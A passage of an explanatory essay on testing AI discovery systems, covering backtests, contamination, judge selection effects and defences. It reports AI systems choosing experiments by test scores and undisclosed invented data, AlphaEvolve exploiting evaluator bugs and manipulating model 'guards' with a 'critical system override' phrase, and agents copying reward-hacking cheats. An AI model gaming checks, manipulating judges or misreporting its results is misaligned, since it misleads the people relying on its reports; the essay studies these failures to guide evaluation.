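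Co-Scientist also suggested that the islands might spread by conjugation, without using phages, and this may have been its most interesting output. Penadés and Costa had never considered the idea, although Costa is an expert on conjugation. They asked Eduardo Rocha, who studies both subjects, and he had not thought of it either. The lab has begun testing it. If it is true, it will be better evidence of discovery than the hypothesis about tails, but a scorer who counted only matches with the hidden answer would record it as a mistake.

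### Counting hits over many discoveries

Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. Meliha Yetisgen-Yildiz and Wanda Pratt proposed a more systematic test for literature-based discovery in 2009. The evaluator divides the literature at a date, lets the system propose links using only the earlier part, and looks for those links in the later part. If *P* is the set of proposals and *F* is the set of links that first appear after the date, then

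precision = |*P* ∩ *F*| / |*P*| and recall = |*P* ∩ *F*| / |*F*|.

Precision is the proportion of proposals that later appeared, and recall is the proportion of later links that the system proposed.

Suppose no paper has connected any of 10,000 drug-disease pairs by 2015, and papers connect 200 of them in the next five years. A generator proposes 100 pairs, and 12 of them are among those 200. Suppose also that 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs involve a few heavily studied drugs, and that these include 100 of the 200 pairs that papers later connect.

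| How the 100 proposals were chosen | Hits | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the generator | 12 | 12% | 6% |
| At random from all pairs | 2 expected | 2% | 1% |
| At random from pairs with a heavily studied drug | 10 expected | 10% | 5% |

The generator looks excellent against the first baseline, since random choices would get 12 or more hits only about once in a million attempts. But the same result is hardly evidence of skill against the second baseline, because choosing popular drugs at random would do at least as well nearly 30% of the time. A generator that has learned only which drugs are popular can therefore get an impressive score unless the evaluator includes a baseline for popularity.

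Conversely, a good idea counts as a miss if nobody pursues it. A generator might make 100 proposals, including 40 treatments that would work but involve obscure drugs. If researchers try only one of the 100, the generator's measured precision is 1%, which is worse than choosing at random. Fish oil for Raynaud's would have counted as a miss if a program had proposed it in 1980 and the test had ended in 1985.

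The publication date of a discovery can also depend on things that have little to do with the idea. Penadés was almost ready to publish on the cf-PICIs in 2010, but a senior colleague warned him that people would mistake them for defective phages. The paper came out in 2023, so a test covering the years in between would have marked a correct description of cf-PICIs as wrong.

### Scoring ideas by later citations

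*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) applied a time-split test to 200 machine-learning research ideas that Llama 3.3 70B produced. For half of them, the model started from an existing paper and retrieved others from before June 2023; for the rest, it received only the name of a topic.

Jiang then used embeddings to compare each idea with 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025. A paper counted as a match if it was among the idea's 20 nearest and had a similarity of at least 0.96. Each paper *p* had an impact score,

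*h(p)* = 0.6*c* + 0.4*v*,

where *c* is its citation count on a scale from 0 to 1, with the most-cited paper at 1, and *v* is 1 if the paper appeared at a top conference and 0 if it did not. An idea received the highest score among its matches, or zero if it had none.

| | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas with at least one match | 81% | 42% |
| Average number of matches | 9.0 | 3.3 |
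| Average HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Model judge's overall rating, out of 10 | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Model judge's novelty rating, out of 10 | 6.68 | 7.11 |

Among the ideas generated with retrieval, those the judge rated more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29). The correlation for the other ideas was −0.14, which could easily be due to chance. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never materialise.

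That may be true, but a perfect judge of novelty could produce the same correlation. Most papers from 2024 resemble papers from 2022, so an idea close to later work is usually close to earlier work too and deserves a lower novelty rating. HindSight does not check whether an idea was published before June 2023. A system that copied a popular paper from 2022 would match that paper's follow-ups and score well. Comparing each idea with the earlier literature as well would expose the copying.

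Citations also seem to have made little difference to the scores. The median score with retrieval was 0.403, almost certainly 0.4 for a conference paper plus 0.003 for citations. So a typical idea scored well if at least one of its matches had appeared at a top conference, which is more likely for ideas in crowded areas because they have more matches. If one matching paper in five appeared at such a conference, an idea with three matches would have at least one from a top conference 49% of the time, and an idea with nine matches 87% of the time.

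How much retrieval helps depends heavily on the similarity threshold for a match. Almost all similarities between papers in this field fell between 0.91 and 0.98. Ideas generated with retrieval scored higher than the others at every threshold, but the factor was 1.1 at 0.93, the reported 2.5 at Jiang's choice of 0.96, and 3.8 at 0.965. The embeddings mainly capture a paper's topic, so a match is weak evidence that the paper contains the same idea.

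Jiang acknowledges that the score favours conformity and that an idea that scores zero may still be good. One of the judge's favourites, a game-theoretic approach to aligning several AI systems, matched nothing. Jiang plausibly considers it too broad to publish, but the lack of a match could equally mean that nobody had tried it yet.

### Keeping the answers out

The dates in the HindSight test create a more basic problem. Jiang split the literature at June 2023, but Llama's training data ran until December 2023, so it may have included papers from the first six months of the period the model was supposed to predict. Jiang describes these six months as a safety margin, but a safety margin would require the training data to end before the split. One of Jiang's main examples of success is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a method for guiding image generators. The IP-Adapter paper had 1,397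 citations and appeared in August 2023, within those six months.

Contamination cannot easily explain the gap between the two kinds of ideas, since the same model produced both. However, a related paper might help a model recall what came next. Jiang could reduce the problem by counting only matches from 2024 onward, but a model trained until December 2023 would still know which topics had become popular in the second half of that year.

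A secret answer, like the one about phage tails, gives better protection than a cutoff date. But the question can still contain hints, because the person who writes it knows which facts matter and which to leave out. If the background narrows the possibilities to ten reasonable explanations, a system that lists five of them at random will include the right one half the time and put it first one time in ten. It would help to have someone who doesn't know the answer write the background, and to mix in questions that the published literature cannot answer.

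Another approach is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues did this in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019). They were looking for new thermoelectrics, materials that convert heat into electricity. They trained a model on the abstracts of scientific papers to learn which words occur in similar contexts, and ranked materials by how close their names were to the word "thermoelectric" in the model. They then repeated the training for a series of past years, each time using only abstracts published up to that year.

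On average, researchers were eight times as likely to study a material as a thermoelectric within five years if it was in the model's top 50 than if it was picked at random from those not yet studied for this purpose. The factor fell to three when the comparison included only materials with a band gap, an electronic property that good thermoelectrics usually need. This is still a real success, and the model cannot have learned the answers from later papers. But a material counted as a hit if researchers studied it, whether or not it worked well, so the test mainly measured how well the model anticipated their choices.

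Training a capable language model this way is harder because there is much less old text. Ranke-4B, a family of models from a group led from the University of Zurich, was trained on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. Llama 3.3 was trained on about 15 trillion. The Ranke models show that training without later text is possible, but if one of them failed to anticipate a discovery, its small size might be the reason. If one succeeded, researchers would need to check the training data for modern prefaces, footnotes and wrongly dated documents.

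Demis Hassabis has suggested giving a model the knowledge of 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be extraordinary, but the question could contain a hint. Asking the model to reconcile gravity with relativity would reveal which problem was worth years of work. The knowledge of 1911 could also include what Einstein had published by then on how gravity bends light.

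### From one inference to new discoveries

A backtest without contamination can show that a system is able to make a particular inference from particular material, as Co-Scientist did with the phage tails. To conclude that a system will find things nobody knows, we also need to know how often the material contains an answer and how many wrong hypotheses the system produces along with the right ones.

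Suppose a system gives five hypotheses per question and includes the right one for half of the questions that published work can answer. A backtest that uses only such questions will report a success rate of 50%. If the same system is given 100 open questions, of which published work can answer ten, five of its 500 hypotheses, or 1%, will be right answers from the literature. Penadés recognised the right hypothesis at once because he had already done the experiments, but with an open question, somebody has to test the candidates.

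Google's collaborators have tested some of Co-Scientist's suggestions in this way. They asked it for existing drugs that nobody had tested against acute myeloid leukaemia, even in the laboratory, and experts chose three from the top of its list. One, KIRA6, clearly slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. Without a comparison group of drugs picked some other way, it is hard to say whether one in three is better than chance.

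The work on liver fibrosis included a small comparison. Gary Peltz of Stanford told New Scientist that two of the three drugs Co-Scientist selected showed promise in tests on miniature human livers, while neither of the two he had chosen himself did. But if exactly two of the five drugs would show promise in these tests, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time.

The novelty of the liver results is also disputed. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics said the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis and that "there is nothing new here". The journal version still describes the drugs' targets as novel, but acknowledges that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and may miss important earlier work behind paywalls.

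## What happens when a system is optimised against a novelty score?

Sternlicht and colleagues point out that many generators use a novelty judge to filter their own ideas. A judge that compares two groups of ideas fairly well can still be badly wrong about the ideas it selects. One reason is the selection effect, meaning that the highest-scoring idea is often one the judge happened to overrate. This effect occurs even without any learning, and it is easy to calculate. Another reason is reward exploitation, which becomes more likely when the scores also guide what the system produces next.

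### How much of a winning score is luck?

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 ideas, and a judge scores each one at its true value plus an error. The values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top score will be about 4.6 on average, but the idea that receives it has an expected true value of only about 2.3. The true value of the best idea in the batch averages about 3.2, and the judge will probably not rank that idea first.

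More generally, let τ be the standard deviation of the true values, σ that of the errors, and *m* the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution (3.24 when *n* is 1,000). Then

expected top score = *m*√(τ² + σ²)

expected true value of the winner = *m*τ² / √(τ² + σ²).

The table keeps τ at 1 and varies the other two numbers.

| Ideas judged | Top score, σ = 1 | True value, σ = 1 | Top score, σ = 2 | True value, σ = 2 |
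|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 8.6 | 1.7 |

The noisier judge gives its winner a higher score and picks a worse idea. A developer who compared several judges and kept the one with the highest top scores could therefore end up with the least reliable one. In the 2024 study of human and AI ideas, the reviewers' errors were about 1.4 times as large as the differences between the AI ideas, a ratio between those of the two cases in the table.

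Generating more ideas still helps, since the true value rises with every row. But a reader needs to know how many ideas were generated. Even if all 1,000 ideas were equally good, the top one would score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Someone who heard about only that idea would take this for a one-in-1,700 result.

A second judge can correct the inflated score if its errors are independent of the first's. With σ = 1, such a judge will give the winner 2.3 on average, which is the winner's expected true value. But if the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second score will average 3.4. Running the same model again is a poor check because its errors tend to recur.

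The second judge also has to rate the idea that the first one chose. Sinhahajari and colleagues count a combined win for a generator when both of their judges rate one of its five questions above the human question, but the two judges may pick different questions. Two judges ranking the six questions at random would produce a combined win 69% of the time. If one judge chose the question and the other compared it with the human one, the random win rate would fall to 50%.

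The calculation is too optimistic if the judge has blind spots. Suppose the judge adds 10 points to one idea in 200, perhaps because it fails to recognise old results in unfamiliar vocabulary. About five of the 1,000 ideas will get the extra points, and one of those five will almost certainly get the top score. The expected true value of the winning idea is then about 0.8 instead of 2.3, even though the judge is as accurate as before on the other 99.5% of ideas. An ordinary test of the judge's accuracy might include none of the ideas it overrates.

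### Do AI scientists choose results by their test scores?

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for selection and other bad practices in two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. The systems were Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, whose workshop paper passed peer review. Each had to learn a hidden rule for classifying sequences of coloured shapes, a task the team invented so that neither system could have seen it in training.

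Luo and colleagues tested selection by using each system's own scoring function to choose the best of five finished experiments. In the original set, the experiment that did best in training and validation also did best on the test data. They then reversed the test results and changed nothing else. Researchers are supposed to choose a method before looking at its test results, so the reversal should not have affected the choice.

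| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems evidently used the test results to choose, and The AI Scientist v2 gave them more weight than anything else. How much this inflates a published result depends on the number of attempts and the size of the test. If five methods all had a true accuracy of 70%, with independent errors, the best result would average about 70.5% on 10,000 test cases and about 75% on 100. The practice is wrong in both cases, but it inflates the result much more when the test set is small.

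The other tests found carelessness more often than anything resembling cheating:

- The systems had to choose four datasets from a list of 20. Agent Laboratory simply took the first four in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty until the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset. After that, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level.
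- To detect peeking at test data, the team gave 20% or 30% of the test cases the wrong label, so that honest accuracy could not be much above 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked. But four runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, because the system had cut down the supplied data or invented its own. The papers did not always disclose this.
- The systems could report two equally valid measures of accuracy, one of which the team had made less flattering. Agent Laboratory reported only the first measure whenever a particular one came first in the instructions, even when that was the less flattering one. The AI Scientist v2 often reported neither and used something else.

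An accuracy of 100% is as misleading when a system invented the data as when it peeked at the test data, and a scoring function that rewards high accuracy will favour both. These 2025 systems ran on models that are now well out of date, so the percentages may be quite different today. But the flaw in the selection step is part of the systems' design, so a better model would not necessarily remove it.

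### How AlphaEvolve exploited its checkers

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a collection of programs that search for mathematical objects, such as dense packings of shapes. A language model rewrites the better programs, and an evaluator runs the new versions and scores what they find. The highest-scoring programs are kept for further rewriting. If one program benefits from a mistake in the evaluator, programs derived from it can exploit that mistake further.

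In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and describe a "cheating phenomenon". In their first attempt, AlphaEvolve had to propose a function that maximised a ratio of integrals. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

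An evaluator that checks a function only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 will estimate the integral of sin²(10π*x*) as zero, because the function is zero at all those points. The true value is one half. The team recommends allowing only step functions with fixed step sizes, which worked well on similar problems. Mathematicians had already proved that no function could score above 0.411 on the team's problem, and without that proof, an error in the evaluator might have looked like a breakthrough.

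Another exploit relied on a mathematical mistake in the score. The problem was to find the smallest possible proportion of triangles in a large graph, for every proportion of edges. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs, and each gave a point on a chart. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But the true curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two points on the curve can pass below it.

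For example, a graph with half of all possible edges can be triangle-free, and one with two thirds of the edges must have at least 22.2% of the possible triangles. A straight line between these points gives a minimum of 13.3% for a graph with 60% of the edges, but the true minimum is 14.2%. AlphaEvolve placed its points to exploit such gaps and scored better than the best possible answer.

Georgiev and colleagues repaired the score using the facts that removing edges never creates triangles and that adding edges can increase the proportion of triangles by at most three times as much as the proportion of edges. From each point, the new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area below all of these lines. In the example, this gives 22.2% at 60% of the edges. That is too high, but an overestimate cannot let the score beat the true optimum,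 no matter where AlphaEvolve puts its points. With this evaluator, the search converged on the correct curve.

The exploits most relevant to novelty scores are those in which a language model was part of the evaluation. In one game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning an inexpensive language model that had access to it. The programs found questions that led the model to reveal the function in its answer. The team then restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no", which stopped the leak, but many of the answers were wrong.

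In one logic puzzle, AlphaEvolve searched for a way to win a $110 prize by questioning three guards, played by cheap models, some of which lied. It soon found a strategy that should have won every time, but this averaged only $83 because the models misinterpreted the convoluted questions. After many attempts at clearer wording, AlphaEvolve switched to telling the guard that a "critical system override" had suspended the guard's personality and that it must tell the truth, which averaged the full $110. The earlier strategy had already solved the puzzle, so the higher score came from manipulating the guards.

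A generator could also use the text of its research proposal to influence a model judge. Luo and colleagues note that human authors have already hidden messages in papers to influence AI reviewers, so it would not be surprising if generators came to do something similar.

### Training a generator on a judge's ratings

Some recent projects train the generator on such ratings. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), for instance, the reward depends only on the final proposal, and the model has to learn which steps, such as searching distant fields or consulting a simulated colleague, lead to a high reward.

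In a common training method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes several ideas for the same question. Training then makes each idea more or less likely according to

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

where *rᵢ* is the reward for idea *i*. Suppose four ideas are equally good, but one describes itself as unprecedented and the judge gives it 6 instead of 5. That idea gets *A* = 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the judge had given it only 5.1, the values would be exactly the same, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards. So even a slight bias in the judge can have a strong effect when the ideas are otherwise tied.

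*Debate as Reward* (2026) reports "numerous forms of reward hacking" in a generator's outputs during training. In response, the researchers revised the judge's prompt and had several model agents deliberate. They also based the reward on detecting similarity to earlier work, which they considered more reliable than asking a model about novelty. They checked the revisions against 177 expert-annotated examples from several training runs.

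Testing the judge on examples from training is sensible because they include the kinds of idea that had fooled it. But they can only show that the judge now handles the old exploits, and further training may produce new ones. *IdeaReward* (2026) introduces a model for scoring research ideas and tests it on 3,056 preferences between ideas. High accuracy on this fixed collection would likewise not show how the scores will behave once a generator has learned to raise them.

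*TIGER* (2026) trains a generator to suit a particular researcher's taste. A separate model rewrites each idea in neutral language before it is scored, so persuasive wording alone doesn't raise the score. The scoring models also stay fixed throughout training. These precautions should work against an idea that is described as unprecedented. But if an old theorem about friendships were restated in terms of proteins, it would still be about proteins after a neutral rewrite, and could still look new.

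The most direct check would be to have experts rate ideas from before and after training, without knowing which are which. If the judge's ratings go up and the experts' do not, the generator has probably learned to raise the judge's ratings without producing more novel ideas. The experts should see a random sample of the ideas, because showing them only the ones the judge rated highest would bring back the selection effect.

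### How one accepted cheat leads to others

An exploit can also spread without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone, 7% broke the rule.

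Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' code that labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Labelling cheats as rejected reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

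Agents may have copied accepted cheats because they took the label as permission, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note said an audit had reversed the acceptance. They could also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why so many copied rejected cheats. Early warnings worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and two after a second. But once the cheat was recorded as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

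Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating carried over to new problems only some of the time. When a new problem came up in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread widely on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

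Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems, so nobody knows how often this would happen among agents that propose hypotheses. But many discovery systems keep a shared record of high-scoring outputs for later attempts to build on. Vaid's results suggest that developers should remove any exploit they find in such a record rather than just mark it as rejected, because later attempts may still copy it.

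### What each defence stops

The defences against these failures are not interchangeable:

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A scorer that the generator cannot alter | Forged records and edited tests | Outputs that exploit the scorer's mistakes |
| Fresh judges | Credit for the first judge's lucky errors | Errors that the judges share |
| Exact verification | False proofs and invalid constructions | Known, trivial or unimportant results |
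| Hidden tests | Outputs fitted to particular test cases | Selection, if the system keeps seeing the results |
| Published denominators | Presenting one success in 1,000 as typical | Wrong scores for individual ideas |
| Full logs and code | Undisclosed changes to data and measures | Problems that the logs do not record, or that auditors miss |

Exact verification is the strongest of these where it is possible. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) uses fixed programs to check candidate answers to hard problems, so persuasive wording has no effect. But exact verification can be slow. On one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that used rounded arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. A system could search with the fast evaluator and check the best results with the exact one.

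Georgiev and colleagues also published their results on all the problems they tried, including those where AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known answer. The equivalent for an idea generator would be to report the number of ideas it produced and the number that people tested.

Luo and colleagues measured the value of logs by having a model look for the four kinds of bad practice in finished projects, half of which contained the problem in question. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a given problem, about 78% of the projects it flagged would be false positives, so a person would need to check each one.

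### When a secure score measures the wrong thing

Even when a scorer's code is protected, as it was in Lenat's Eurisko, its formula may be a poor measure of novelty. If the formula gives higher scores to unfamiliar words, a generator can raise its score by using such words, and a second scorer with the same formula will give the same score.

AlphaEvolve's work on a 2025 Mathematical Olympiad problem is a small example of this. The problem asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a square grid while leaving exactly one uncovered cell in each row and column. The team asked for a method that worked for grids of every size but scored it only on perfect-square sizes, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those but performed inconsistently on other sizes. A hidden test on other sizes would have revealed the inconsistency, but only because it would have measured something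 the score left out.

The mismatch was harder to see in a problem about finding sets of whole numbers with few different sums and few different products. For sets of about 30,000 numbers, AlphaEvolve slightly beat the best known growth rate, and the evaluator had counted correctly. But the mathematical question is about what happens as the sets grow without limit. Georgiev and colleagues analysed the construction and concluded that its advantage came from the relatively small size of the sets and would become negligible for much larger ones.
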